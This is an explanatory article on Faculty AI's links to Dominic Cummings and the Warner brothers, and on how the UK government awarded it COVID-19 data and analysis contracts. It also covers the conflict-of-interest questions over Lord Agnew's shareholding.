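# Faculty AI's ties to Downing Street and its UK government contracts

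## Faculty, the Warner brothers and Downing Street

Faculty is an artificial intelligence consultancy based in London. Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes founded it in 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative. It operated for several years as ASI Data Science before becoming Faculty in 2019. The consultancy Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026 and now owns it.

Faculty attracted more public notice than most companies of its kind because of the people its founders knew. In 2016 it worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Dominic Cummings, who directed that campaign, became Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019. Ben Warner, Marc's brother, had spent four years at Faculty and joined Cummings in Downing Street that December. A minister, Lord Agnew, held shares in the company. By March 2020 Faculty was helping to build the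 data systems the government used to track the COVID-19 pandemic, and critics soon asked whether these connections had anything to do with its public contracts.

Faculty began as a training business. Marc Warner was a research fellow in physics at Harvard when he found American programmes that trained people with doctorates as commercial data scientists. He told Oscar Williams, for the 2021 New Statesman profile *Without Marc Warner “thousands would be dead”*, that he set up a British version with Brookes, a friend from secondary school, and Ma, whom he had met during his PhD. Fellows on the programme worked temporarily on a client's problem, and Faculty could then hire the best of them. The company later added consultancy. It builds AI systems around each client's data, and much of what the client pays for is the work of the people who build them.

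Marc Warner (2023) described some of Faculty's government work in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Faculty made a tool for the Home Office that detects Islamic State propaganda videos, advised the environment department on enforcing fishing rules, and helped the Department for Education to open up a large dataset without exposing the individuals in it. Williams put the company's launch in August 2015, but Warner told the Inquiry that one of its fellows was already on an NHS project in March 2015, so 2014 is the more likely date.

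### How a department buys services

Much of the later argument is about how Faculty got its contracts, and a UK department can buy services in several ways. The standard route is open competition, in which the department advertises the work, any supplier can bid, and officials score the bids against criteria set in advance. A call-off is quicker. The department orders from a supplier that the government has already admitted to a framework or a dynamic purchasing system (both are standing lists of approved suppliers), with or without a further round of bidding. In a direct award, the department chooses a supplier without inviting rival bids. Emergency procurement is a direct award on grounds of extreme urgency. During the pandemic, regulation 32(2)(c) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 allowed this only if the department could not have foreseen the emergency and had not caused it, the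 ordinary timetable was too slow, and the purchase went no further than strictly necessary.

A department can also add work to an existing contract. The 2015 regulations allowed this within limits, for instance where the original terms provided for it, or where a need arose that a careful buyer could not have foreseen and the extra cost was no more than half the original price. There is no new competition, so a supplier can end up doing work rather different from what the bidders competed for. The public can check most of this in the contract award notice, the official online record of a contract's supplier, value, dates and method of award, which the department publishes after choosing the supplier. The method matters to anyone who suspects favouritism, because a well-placed friend may be able to influence a direct award just by suggesting a name, but would have to influence the officials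 who score the bids to tilt an open competition.

### Vote Leave and Dynamic Maps

Cummings hired the company in 2016 to model data for Vote Leave, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. Ben Warner did some of the work. In *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023), he told the Inquiry that he had been a data science consultant to the campaign while employed at ASI, but his London School of Economics profile calls him the architect of the campaign's data and marketing strategy. Journalists have put the company's fee at £70,000 and at £114,000. They may have been counting different sets of the invoices that Vote Leave filed with the Electoral Commission, so neither figure is safe to quote as the total. Cummings praised the company's data scientists on his blog, where he argued that physicists and mathematicians regularly invade other fields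 and "other fields do not invade theirs".

Cummings's private consultancy, Dynamic Maps, paid Faculty almost £260,000 over 2018 and 2019. The Guardian uncovered the payments in July 2020, and The Week reported that both Cummings and Faculty declined to explain them. A year later, Williams still described the work as unexplained.

The money went from Cummings's company to Faculty, so he was a customer, and a customer does not ordinarily profit when his supplier wins a government contract. But a quarter of a million pounds is a lot for one man's consultancy to spend on data science, and the payments are good evidence of a business relationship that outlasted the referendum and ran into the year he entered Downing Street. The Week gave no monthly breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the money was paid after July 2019. Dynamic Maps may have bought the work for a client or for one of Cummings's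 own projects. Faculty's lawyers rejected any suggestion that he had given the company preferential treatment, but that does not explain what he bought.

### Ben Warner's route to No 10

Ben Warner trained as a physicist too. He went to ASI in September 2015, by his own account to learn machine learning for his physics career, and led a data science team there from 2016. In that role he advised government departments and helped write the official guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector. In September 2019 he left for Hanbury Strategy, a political consultancy, to work on polling. Faculty says it gave up political work that year.

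Accounts of Ben Warner's work for the Conservative Party that autumn appear to conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* linked his recruitment to the party's general election campaign. According to press reports from December 2019, Cummings brought him in to run the party's private computer model, which forecast 364 Conservative seats. The party won 365. His LSE profile also credits his team with a model that came within one seat of the result. But Warner told the Inquiry that he was not a party member and had "never had any involvement with political parties". Both can be true if he counts modelling for a party through a consultancy as work for a client. He made a similar distinction about Vote Leave, describing it in the same sentence as something he had done as a consultant. Most people would still consider running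 a party's election model a form of involvement.

He started at No 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after the election, at Cummings's suggestion. He was a special adviser, which is normally a political appointment, and he conceded that this was odd. He said the main reason was that the government can appoint special advisers quickly and easily, and a secondary reason was that he would report directly to Cummings. In February, officials tried to make him an expert adviser instead. He objected because nobody could tell him what he would earn, and he remained a special adviser.

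Cummings told MPs on 26 May 2021 that he had hired Warner to start building "a proper data and analytical office" because No 10 badly lacked such skills (House of Commons, *Coronavirus*, 2021). Warner justified the appointment in the same way, telling the Inquiry that when he arrived the building had no specialist in science, analytics, data or technology.

The office they wanted became 10DS, the data science team at 10 Downing Street. In *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2025), Warner said he set it up with others after the start of the pandemic had exposed the gap. According to the team's *10 Data Science*, it formed in mid-2020 to improve how data and evidence inform key decisions. Its first members were on loan from the prime minister's implementation unit, the Office for National Statistics and elsewhere. Warner thought the team needed a civil servant in charge to last, and Laura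 Gilbert became director that September.

In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Lewis Lloyd argued that the planned unit would make little difference while departments still held poor data on old systems. He found no mention of ethics in the information pack for the director's job, and he expected departments to resent challenge from a No 10 they already distrusted.

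Lloyd's worries were about Whitehall and he did not raise Faculty, but there is a connection. In a 2026 interview, Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner said he founded 10DS to make Downing Street "a more intelligent customer around technology, data and analytics". That is a sensible aim, but the person teaching No 10 how to buy and use data science had come from a company that sold it and that his brother still ran.

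### March 2020 and "plan B"

Marc Warner became involved with Downing Street through Faculty's work for the health service. In January 2020 Faculty won a contract with NHSX, the government unit then responsible for digital technology and data in the NHS, after what he described as an open competition. On 3 March he met Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, and offered to help with the virus. He and three senior colleagues then began working on it full time. Faculty and several larger technology companies started gathering figures from across the NHS, and for a few weeks, he told the Inquiry, Faculty understood those figures about as well as anyone in the country. He gave the example of a patient who enters intensive care at 11pm, after the last ward round. One official might count that patient today and another tomorrow, so someone in the room had to know which day was used.

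Warner was alarmed to learn that the government planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it. Cases would peak in the summer, and the country would end up with herd immunity, the point at which so many people have had a disease that it no longer spreads easily. On 7 and 8 March he wrote slides comparing the lowest estimate of people needing hospital treatment, 200,000, with the NHS's 100,000 beds. He wrote that the NHS would be "completely overwhelmed" at the peak. He sent the slides to his brother and Gould, and thought the slides probably reached Cummings then or soon afterwards.

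Cummings told MPs that Warner had warned him the plan "could easily be mad" and had asked whether he and some others should start thinking about a plan B. Marc Warner remembered sending Cummings messages that week too, one of them headed something like "Code Red". He could not produce them, but thought he had probably sent them by WhatsApp, where he cleared his messages to comply with clients' data rules, or from an NHS email account he could no longer open. The exact words of the warning therefore rest on memory, but the surviving slides record its substance.

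Ben Warner first attended SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, on 13 February 2020. Cummings told MPs that he had sent Warner, while Warner recalled suggesting it himself to Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, as they left an exercise the day before. At the meeting of 13 March, the scientists concluded that Britain had more cases than they had thought. Warner asked whether the planned measures were enough, and he recalled three of the leading experts present saying firmly that they were not. David Halpern, who ran the government's behavioural science unit, wrote in a note that the country was not ready. Warner gave his own assessment in blunter terms. The Inquiry saw the note three years later, as the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023) reported.

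That evening Ben Warner took Cummings and several officials through the figures at a whiteboard in the prime minister's office. He drew a steep curve for an unchecked epidemic, a flatter one for the government's plan, and a wiggly line marked "Plan B" that stayed below NHS capacity. Staying below capacity would probably mean a lockdown. He and Cummings then went to dinner with Marc Warner and Laura Pimpin, an epidemiologist. Cummings asked Marc Warner and Pimpin to come in the next day.

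On Saturday 14 March the group drew a second whiteboard, with a graph labelled "the Actual Plan", and Cummings wheeled it in to show Johnson. Ben Warner spoke first, then Cummings. Marc Warner was there in case the prime minister had questions about the data. Johnson had none, and Marc Warner "said almost nothing".

Williams, working from Cummings's evidence, wrote instead that Marc Warner helped to sketch plan B in Johnson's study on the Friday and was not at the Saturday meeting. The brothers' statements are probably more reliable, because both men signed them as true, the two accounts agree, and Ben Warner had photographs of both whiteboards to work from. Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

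Fourteen months later Cummings told MPs that Marc Warner was "one of the smartest and most ethical people I have ever met". He said that if he had been prime minister, he would have put Warner in charge of the whole response with something close to "kingly authority". He also said that without Warner thousands of people would be dead.

The evidence does not fully support the last claim. Warner saw the problem early and told people who could act on it, but he was not alone. By 10 March, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College had sent Ben Warner modelling that showed demand for beds outstripping supply. On 15 March, Angela McLean, the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, circulated a graph almost the same as the one on the whiteboard. Because so many people reached the same view within days, it is hard to say how much later the lockdown would have come without any one of them. Someone who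 had worked with Faculty also pointed out to Williams that Cummings tends to use superlatives. Cummings's testimony is better evidence of his high regard for Warner, which predated the pandemic. Warner's own statement lists Cummings among the people with whom he already had a personal relationship.

### A contractor and his brother in the room

Ben Warner attended almost every SAGE meeting for the rest of his time in government. He was an observer and thought he had spoken perhaps ten times. Marc Warner attended once, on 18 March, as an observer for NHSX. Other Faculty staff regularly joined SAGE's modelling subgroup from early April. Criticism began that spring, when the Guardian published a series of stories about who had been attending.

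One complaint was that political advisers at SAGE, which exists to tell ministers what the science shows, might influence what the scientists were willing to say. This applied to Cummings and Ben Warner regardless of Marc Warner's business. The other complaint was commercial and concerned Marc Warner. His company sold data systems, and it could learn what the government was going to need before its competitors did, and perhaps influence what the government decided it needed. Ben Warner's job at No 10, working for Cummings, who admired both brothers, made it harder for outsiders to believe that the company was being treated like any other.

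Marc Warner has replied that he went where he was asked to go, mostly by the NHS, and that he gave no substantive advice at SAGE. His role was to find out what information decision-makers wanted, so that Faculty could build it. This is normal for a supplier in the middle of a job, but it is also close to what concerned the critics, since learning what the customer wants helps a company that intends to bid again.

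SAGE was less important than two small meetings with the prime minister that Warner had already attended by 18 March. He told the Inquiry that Cummings had asked him to attend them. At one, Johnson accepted that he would probably have to change the country's strategy. Warner's support for a lockdown does not look self-interested, since lockdowns were not part of Faculty's business. But a reply based on the NHS's wishes does not explain why he was at those two meetings.

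He also said that having a brother at No 10 was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy, and that he disclosed it anyway, informally when he started and formally on 1 April 2020. The formal disclosure came more than two weeks after the brothers had sat together in the prime minister's office. Everyone there probably knew they were brothers, but a written record made at the time would have been more useful to people who were not there.

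Warner rejected the wider charge that Faculty owed its government business to Cummings. He told Williams that Faculty had worked with government "long, long before Johnson was PM", and that he had joined the AI Council, a body of outside experts who advised ministers on artificial intelligence, under Johnson's predecessor, Theresa May. This is a good point about the years before July 2019. Faculty's first government work came in 2016, and Cummings held no government post between then and July 2019, so he was in no position to steer contracts to anyone.

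Faculty's government work began in the same year as its work for Vote Leave, so it does not clearly predate the link with Cummings. The NHSX competition, from which the pandemic work grew, took place in December 2019, when Cummings was in Downing Street and Ben Warner was just arriving. Cummings told MPs that in January and February he was holding weekly meetings in the Cabinet Room on reforming government procurement. The meetings show that procurement was among his top priorities, but they were about the system as a whole and are not evidence that he was involved in any particular award.

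### After Cummings

Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020. Ben Warner stayed on under Dan Rosenfield, the prime minister's new chief of staff, and resigned on 18 May 2021, eight days before Cummings gave evidence to MPs. Warner said he had met most of his aims and that the people now running 10DS would do better without him.

In 2023 Ben Warner co-founded Electric Twin with Alex Cooper, a former director of mass testing at the health department whom he had met during the pandemic. The company builds AI models of a population to predict how real people would answer survey questions. Simon Case, who was Cabinet Secretary for part of Warner's time at No 10, has since joined its board. Warner told Government Transformation that he badly wanted to help government, but that selling to it meant getting onto frameworks and filling in documents. He said the rules showed a loss of trust in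 civil servants' judgement. In the first lockdown, he recalled, his team had used emergency procurement to buy survey data on how the public was behaving, but by the second they could no longer do so. This appears to be the polling he mentioned to the Inquiry in 2023, when he said that the way the government bought it had later gone to judicial review.

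## The COVID-19 contracts

Between February 2020 and March 2021, Faculty won at least six contracts that involved pandemic work. Five were call-offs, at least four of them through G-Cloud, a framework whose approved suppliers list their services and prices in an online catalogue. Departments can buy from the catalogue without advertising the work. A call-off made without inviting rival bids is also a direct award. The values below come from the contract notices and may differ from what the departments paid.

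| Buyer | Work | Value | Dates | Method of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHSX | AI Lab, then the Data Store | £930,000 | 13 February to 3 August 2020 | Call-off (after a competition, according to Faculty) |
| Business department (BEIS) | Effects of the pandemic on business | £264,000 | 23 March to 23 September 2020 | Direct award through G-Cloud |
| Health department, for NHSX | "COVID-19 DataCell" | £2,331,398 | 1 April to 30 September 2020 | Direct award through G-Cloud |
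| Housing ministry (MHCLG) | Analysis of tweets and local reports | £400,000 | 16 April to 16 July 2020 | Direct award through G-Cloud |
| BEIS | Effects of the pandemic on business | £120,000 | 23 June to 10 July 2020 | Call-off, competition unclear |
| NHSX | Validation service for a database of chest images | £499,963 | 1 March to 30 August 2021 | Unclear |

### The NHS COVID-19 Data Store

Most of the money was for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, a database that combined figures from across the health service. Officials needed to know where the virus was spreading and which hospitals were running short of beds or equipment, but separate organisations kept the figures in spreadsheets that soon went out of date. The government announced the project on 28 March 2020 in an NHSX blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic*.

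NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment NHS COVID-19 Data Store* (2022) lists 35 groups of data and states that more would follow. The 35 groups include hospital admissions, calls to the 111 helpline, COVID-19 test results, care home beds, ventilator orders, oxygen supplies and staff records.

NHS England controlled the store, and Microsoft provided the cloud service that held the data. Palantir, an American data company, mainly supplied software, called Foundry, that joined the data sets and removed inconsistencies between them. Its executive Louis Mosley told HSJ, a magazine for health managers, that Palantir had acted as the "plumbers". Faculty mainly supplied staff, who used the combined data to build dashboards, forecast demand on hospitals and simulate how the epidemic might develop.

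Palantir's first contract was for £1, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS Covid-19 datastore contracts published under pressure from privacy groups*, while Faculty's was for £930,000. Under Faculty's contract, the two companies were to build a dashboard together for decision-makers at every level, from the whole country down to a single hospital. But NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* credits Palantir with the dashboards and lists Faculty's staff among the people who used them.

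### From the AI Lab to the DataCell

NHSX originally hired Faculty, under a £930,000 contract, to advise on setting up the NHS AI Lab, part of a £250 million government programme to use artificial intelligence in healthcare. When the virus arrived, NHSX moved Faculty onto the Data Store under the same contract. The notice on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's website for such records, describes the work as support for the AI Lab "(Covid-19 and BAU [business as usual])".

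Faculty (2020) defended this in a statement on 22 May, saying that the emergency was too urgent for a new purchase and that the company had won the existing contract in "an open competitive tender process conducted in late 2019". The process was not fully open, because only suppliers already on the framework could compete for a call-off. The notice does not confirm that there was a competition, since it uses a category that covers both competitions and direct purchases. It gives a closing date of 20 November 2019. If that is right, bidding closed three weeks before Ben Warner started at No 10, but other evidence puts the competition in December.

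The health department valued the larger NHSX contract at £2,331,398 and dated both the award and the start of work to 1 April 2020, four months before the AI Lab contract was due to end. The notice on Contracts Finder describes it only as "Professional services support to AI Lab", but the attached signed contract has "COVID-19 DataCell" in its title. It appears to be a separate order rather than a revised price for the AI Lab contract, because the two have different reference numbers and signed documents. If the department spent the full value of both contracts, it paid Faculty about £3.26 million for its NHSX work.

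The DataCell work probably needed a second order because the law limits unforeseen additions to a contract to half its original price, and the DataCell contract was worth two and a half times as much as the AI Lab one. UKAuthority reported that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, classed the larger contract as a direct award through G-Cloud. According to The Week, Faculty's lawyers said its NHS contract came from a tender process that Cummings had not influenced. Because the larger contract was a direct award, this could be true only of the smaller one.

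Faculty's statement in May did not mention the DataCell contract, which was already seven weeks old by the official dates. Faculty may have considered it part of the same job, or officials may have agreed it later and given it an earlier start date. The notice does not show which.

### The dispute over who owned the work

Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked for details of the Data Store deals under the Freedom of Information Act on 3 April 2020. According to *BREAKTHROUGH*, Foxglove's own account of the case, officials replied in mid-May that they were still weighing the public interest in openness against the companies' commercial interests. By then Foxglove was working with openDemocracy, a campaigning news site, and the two threatened to sue. On 5 June, hours before they were due to go to court, the government released the contracts.

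openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech* announced that it had obtained all of them and that Faculty was earning more than £1 million. That is probably the £930,000 contract with VAT added. The DataCell contract did not appear on Contracts Finder until September, so the campaigners seem to have won their case without learning of Faculty's largest pandemic contract.

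Faculty and Palantir originally owned the intellectual property they created during the work, including databases, and could use NHS data to train their models. Software suppliers often keep the rights to what they write, but the concern here was that a company might sell other customers a model built with the records of millions of patients, which no competitor could obtain.

According to Foxglove, the government's lawyers admitted that the original terms allowed this. They said that the parties had solved the problem by amending Faculty's contract after Foxglove's request of 3 April. The timing suggests that the request may have prompted the change. openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* reported that, two weeks after the release, the government added that Faculty would give up all its intellectual property to the NHS. Legal experts questioned how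 strong the new protection was.

The government does not appear to have published the amendment. It had released no further details by November 2020, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020). The health department published a redacted copy of the DataCell contract that autumn, but that is a separate order. The original terms are well documented, but the only evidence for the correction is the government's own statement.

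### What patient data Faculty could see

The announcement of 28 March first described all the data in the store as anonymous, then explained that the NHS would replace names and addresses with a pseudonym. Nobody can trace properly anonymous data back to a person, but someone who holds the key to the pseudonyms, or who knows enough about a patient from elsewhere, may be able to identify that patient. Data protection law therefore still treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

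The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The tech firms getting their hands on NHS patient data* (2020) reported that officials had deleted both descriptions from the post by early May. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who leads a privacy research group at Imperial College London, told the Bureau that legal and technical controls could limit but not remove the risk of identifying someone. NHSX replied that the companies could not use the data for their own purposes.

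Faculty repeated the confusion in a statement two weeks later. It called all the data in the store anonymous, then said the NHS had "pseudonymised, aggregated or anonymised" everything before sharing it with Faculty. The second description matches NHS England's, which lists all three kinds of data under Faculty's level of access. NHS England also gave Faculty's staff honorary contracts, which it used when outsiders needed direct access to data.

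Faculty also said that it used no "personal" patient information, meaning information that identified someone. This is consistent with NHS England's account that a small number of NHS staff removed the identifying details in a restricted area before loading the data. However, Faculty's statement does not rule out access to health data. The store held records of individual patients' diagnoses and treatment, and the terms of access allowed Faculty's staff to work with them once the identifying details had been removed. There is no public evidence that Faculty identified any patient or misused the records.

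### The forecasts

The AI Lab contract, as Computer Weekly quoted it, called for short-term and long-term forecasts. Faculty would make the short-term forecasts by extrapolating from existing figures. For the long-term forecasts, it would help Oxford University's Big Data Institute with a simulation of individuals meeting and infecting one another. The Oxford team led that work. Faculty's part was to write an interface that made the model easier to adjust to different outbreaks, and to prepare the code for public release. The Oxford researchers used the simulation to compare designs for a contact-tracing app.

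Faculty's main product was the COVID-19 Early Warning System, which forecast admissions and the need for beds up to three weeks ahead for every NHS trust in England. (A trust runs one or more hospitals.) It used positive tests, 111 calls and data from Apple and Google on how much people were moving around. techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote for the technology trade body, describes the method as Bayesian hierarchical modelling. The forecast for one trust in such a model depends partly on what is happening at neighbouring trusts, so if admissions rise at several trusts in an area but not yet at another, the model raises its forecast for that one too. This helps when a single hospital's daily numbers are small and erratic.

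The system produced about 500 forecasts a day for 137 trusts and had around 1,000 users. Users could see which data had driven a forecast and how earlier forecasts compared with what happened. Keith Willett, who directed NHS England's response to the pandemic, said it let his team review likely problems one to two weeks ahead and discuss them with local leaders.

Willett's testimony is good evidence that the NHS used the forecasts, but it does not show how accurate they were. The only accuracy figure is Faculty's claim, in *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*, that the system was 112% better at predicting admissions than a simpler model. This may mean that the simpler model's errors were a little over twice as large. It cannot mean that the system cut the error by 112%, since a perfect forecast would cut it by 100%. Faculty does not describe the simpler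 model, the measure or the period, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell how far off the forecasts typically were.

Faculty also says the system helped supply managers direct oxygen and ventilators so that no hospital ran out. It may well have helped, but the managers had other information too, and nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of how much the system itself contributed.

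### The housing ministry and the tweets

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government hired Faculty in April 2020 to provide data scientists for three months, at a cost of £400,000. The contract caused more alarm than its size would suggest, partly because the ministry blacked out some of the text. The visible text required Faculty to find and set up "alternative data sources", such as social media, household utility and phone bills, and credit agencies. In *UK government wants your credit details and more*, Coburg (2020) concluded that the government would be able to match a person's credit details with their social media accounts. But the passages he quoted only list possible sources for "monitoring and forecasting", which officials could do with totals for each area, without matching individuals' records.

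A ministry spokesperson said the missing text related to sensitive data the ministry held, according to Paul's *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*. In July a member of the House of Lords asked when the ministry would publish the contract's specific purposes. Lord Greenhalgh, the minister, answered on 27 July that the ministry planned to release an amended version with them included, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2020).

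The new version contained Faculty's proposal for the work, *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), which set out two tasks. Faculty would analyse written reports that the ministry had collected on how local areas were coping, and it would analyse the topics people discussed on social media to understand "public perception and emerging issues of concern to HMG" (Her Majesty's Government). The spokesperson's explanation might fit the local reports, but it does not fit the social media work, which used public posts.

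The new document lifted the old one's redactions and also changed its wording, though press coverage treated the text as otherwise the same. Where the old version listed utility bills, telecom bills and credit agencies, the new one referred only to "data sources". Contracts Finder lists the new document as "contract amendment 01". The ministry may have dropped the idea of using those sources, or it may have preferred not to mention them again. There is no evidence that Faculty ever obtained anyone's bills or credit records.

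Faculty told The New European that it had analysed public Twitter posts containing the words "covid" or "coronavirus", and had removed usernames and profiles as it collected the posts. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, the privacy group that had found the new version, called the work "AI-powered mass political surveillance". If Faculty's description is accurate, that is too strong, because the project tracked topics, not people. Still, "issues of concern" to the government could easily include criticism of it, and the ministry had kept this purpose from the public until after the work ended. Carlo also pointed out that Twitter users are not representative of the public, which is a good reason to doubt how much the ministry learned. The ministry said the service was of a high standard and good value.

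In its proposal, Faculty planned to supply the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff for the first two weeks and about 3.9 after that. If the ministry spent the full £400,000 on a team of that size for 13 weeks, it paid roughly £1,650 per person per day. The ministry redacted the actual rates.

Sources also disagree about whether anyone else could bid. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* states that the ministry asked no other firm because the government had waived the usual rules to save time. Paul described a competitive round with no other competitors. The original notice on Contracts Finder shows a call-off from a framework, which did not require the ministry to waive the rules, so Privacy International's explanation was wrong. The notice doesn't show whether suppliers on the framework competed for the work, but the NAO found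 that it was a direct award, so Privacy International was right that Faculty had no rivals. The only competition had been for a place on the framework, G-Cloud, well before the pandemic.

### The business department

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy gave Faculty its first new contract for the pandemic on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown, and published the notice within two weeks. Faculty was to build tools to estimate the effect of the virus on different industries and areas, and to track business closures almost as they happened. Officials would use the results to decide which businesses most needed money. The contract was worth £264,000 and ran for six months, according to the procurement data company Tussell (2020).

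In June the department placed another order with Faculty, for up to £120,000 of work over less than three weeks. Its notice on Contracts Finder repeats the description of the first contract and keeps an estimated duration of three to six months. The department paid Faculty for time worked rather than for a finished product, so the most likely explanation is that the original budget ran out early, but the department does not appear to have said so. There also seems to be no public account of how well the tools worked or whether they influenced who received support.

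### How much in total?

Estimates of Faculty's government income rose quickly, partly because it kept winning contracts and partly because departments were slow to publish those it had already won. In early June 2020, openDemocracy cited reports of eight contracts worth almost £1.6 million over 18 months. In July, the Guardian counted at least 13 across all departments since early 2018, worth about £3 million in total and including work unrelated to the pandemic.

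The NAO also arrived at £3 million, but for only three pandemic contracts awarded by the end of July. These were almost certainly the DataCell contract, the housing ministry's contract and the first business department contract, which add up to £2,995,398. The match with the Guardian's total is a coincidence. The health department had not yet published the DataCell contract in July, so the Guardian could not have found it on Contracts Finder. Adding it would bring the Guardian's figure to about £5.3 million.

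A mid-2021 count found 17 awards worth £8.3 million, which looks too low as a total for everything since 2018. The six contracts in the table come to £4.5 million. In December 2020 the Home Office awarded Faculty a three-year data science contract worth £2 million, which Contracts Finder lists as work for a law enforcement unit. Early in 2021 Faculty won £128,000 for ["data science enablement"](Contracts Finder (2021)) and £2,380,490 for work whose description on Contracts Finder is only a full stop. These nine awards come to just over £9 million, so the mid-2021 count must have left some out or used lower values than those in the notices.

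## The conflict-of-interest complaint and the auditors' findings

Critics made three claims about Faculty's pandemic contracts, often without distinguishing between them: that people in government had private interests in the company, that the government failed to manage those interests, and that the interests influenced who won the work. A private interest creates a conflict of interest if it could affect a decision, or if a reasonable observer might think it could. Favouritism is a more serious charge and requires evidence that someone used an official position to help the company.

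Spotlight on Corruption, a British anti-corruption charity, set out the complaint in detail in April 2020. It named Lord Agnew, who owned shares in Faculty, and Ben Warner, whose brother ran the company. It also listed Mike Bracken, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, as a small shareholder, though he had left government in 2015. The charity argued that officials were publishing contracts so slowly that outsiders could not spot conflicts of interest. It did not allege that anyone had steered work to Faculty, and it printed the Cabinet Office's denial that Agnew was involved.

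Some journalists went further, implying that Faculty's work for Vote Leave had helped it win government contracts. Under the heading "Cosying up to Cummings", Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) noted that Faculty had won £3 million of official contracts after finishing that work. The order of events is correct, but it is not evidence that one led to the other.

Much of the original reporting came from the Guardian, whose owner, Guardian Media Group, had invested in Faculty through its venture capital fund. If that investment gave the newspaper any motive, it was to leave the company alone, so it is not a reason to discount the stories.

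### Lord Agnew's shares

Agnew became a minister at both the Treasury and the Cabinet Office on 13 February 2020, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Agnew of Oulton*. He oversaw the Government Digital Service, the Cabinet Office unit that checks how departments spend money on technology, and helped oversee pandemic procurement across government. Spotlight found that he held 192,500 of Faculty's A shares, 5% of that class, with full voting rights and a claim on any dividends. He also held 49,979 shares of another class.

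The NAO valued the holding at £90,000. Spotlight gave the nominal value of the two blocks, which comes to £91,642, so the NAO's figure is probably also a nominal value. A nominal value is a fixed face value in a company's records and may be far below what a buyer would pay.

Agnew would not have made much directly from any one contract. If a tenth of the £2.3 million NHSX contract had been profit, and he had owned 5% of the whole company, his share of the profit would have been less than £12,000. He stood to gain more if government work helped the company grow and made his shares more valuable.

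The Cabinet Office replied that Agnew had reported the shares to his permanent secretary, the most senior official in his department, as the Ministerial Code requires. They had also been in the House of Lords register since shortly after his nomination for a peerage in 2017. Spotlight objected that a minister who declares his shares still profits if they rise, and it wanted Agnew to sell his. It pointed out that several other European countries make ministers sell such holdings or hand over control of them.

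MPs raised the shares on 11 June 2020 (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2020). Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, a Labour MP, complained that ministers had major shareholdings in firms winning pandemic work, and asked the government to publish details of all negotiations. Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, took him to mean Agnew. She said the Cabinet Office had confirmed that nobody had broken any rules, and urged MPs to be careful about questioning a colleague's character. Lilian Greenwood, also Labour, then named Faculty and asked what services it would provide and what part Agnew had played in any negotiations. Amanda Milling, another minister, referred her to Mordaunt's answer, which had not addressed either question.

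Agnew took up his new posts on the day NHSX awarded Faculty the £930,000 AI Lab contract. This looks like a coincidence, because the competition had taken place weeks earlier, when he was still an education minister.

The larger NHSX contract is more awkward for the government. Spotlight wrote that the Government Digital Service had to approve digital spending above £100,000, and assumed that the NHSX work fell below that. Both NHSX contracts were in fact worth far more. UKAuthority reported that the NAO nevertheless found that Faculty's three contracts did not need a review by either of Agnew's departments. The NAO is probably right, since it had seen the departments' evidence. The £100,000 rule may have covered building digital services but not hiring analysts.

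The Cabinet Office also told Spotlight that Faculty was working on the pandemic under a modified version of an existing contract. Spotlight added the reply to its article on 23 April, three weeks after the official start of the new DataCell contract. The Cabinet Office may not have known about the new contract. That would support its claim that it had no part in the award, but it would also mean that it was vouching for Agnew without knowing what Faculty had won.

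### What happened to the shares

The NAO described Agnew's interest as having ended and recorded that he relinquished his shares on 23 August 2020, according to Digital Health. But the Guardian had reported on 3 September that he had moved them into a blind trust. In a blind trust, an independent trustee controls the investments and the owner has no say in managing them. The owner still receives the profits, as Spotlight on Corruption (2020) explained later that month.

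Both accounts can be accurate if "relinquished" means that Agnew gave up control. Members of the Lords do not have to register blind trusts, so shares can disappear from the public register while the member still benefits from them. The NAO may have taken the change in the register to mean that he no longer had an interest. He could also have sold the shares, but the reported transfer fits the evidence better.

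Agnew had used a blind trust before. Tes' *Minister owned shares in firm recruited for DfE schools deal* (2018) reported that he held undeclared shares in the recruitment company Zen Educate when the Department for Education, where he was a minister, backed a commercial deal with the company. The department replied that the shares were in a blind trust and that he had complied with the code.

A blind trust works best when the trustee trades often, because the owner gradually loses track of what is in it. Ministers know what they put in at the start, and Spotlight on Corruption (2023) noted that they may even tell the trustee to keep the portfolio much as it is. Faculty's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so Agnew could reasonably have assumed that the trust still held them. By the end of April, four months before he gave up control, the departments had in any case awarded all three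 contracts that the NAO examined.

### The board member and the adviser

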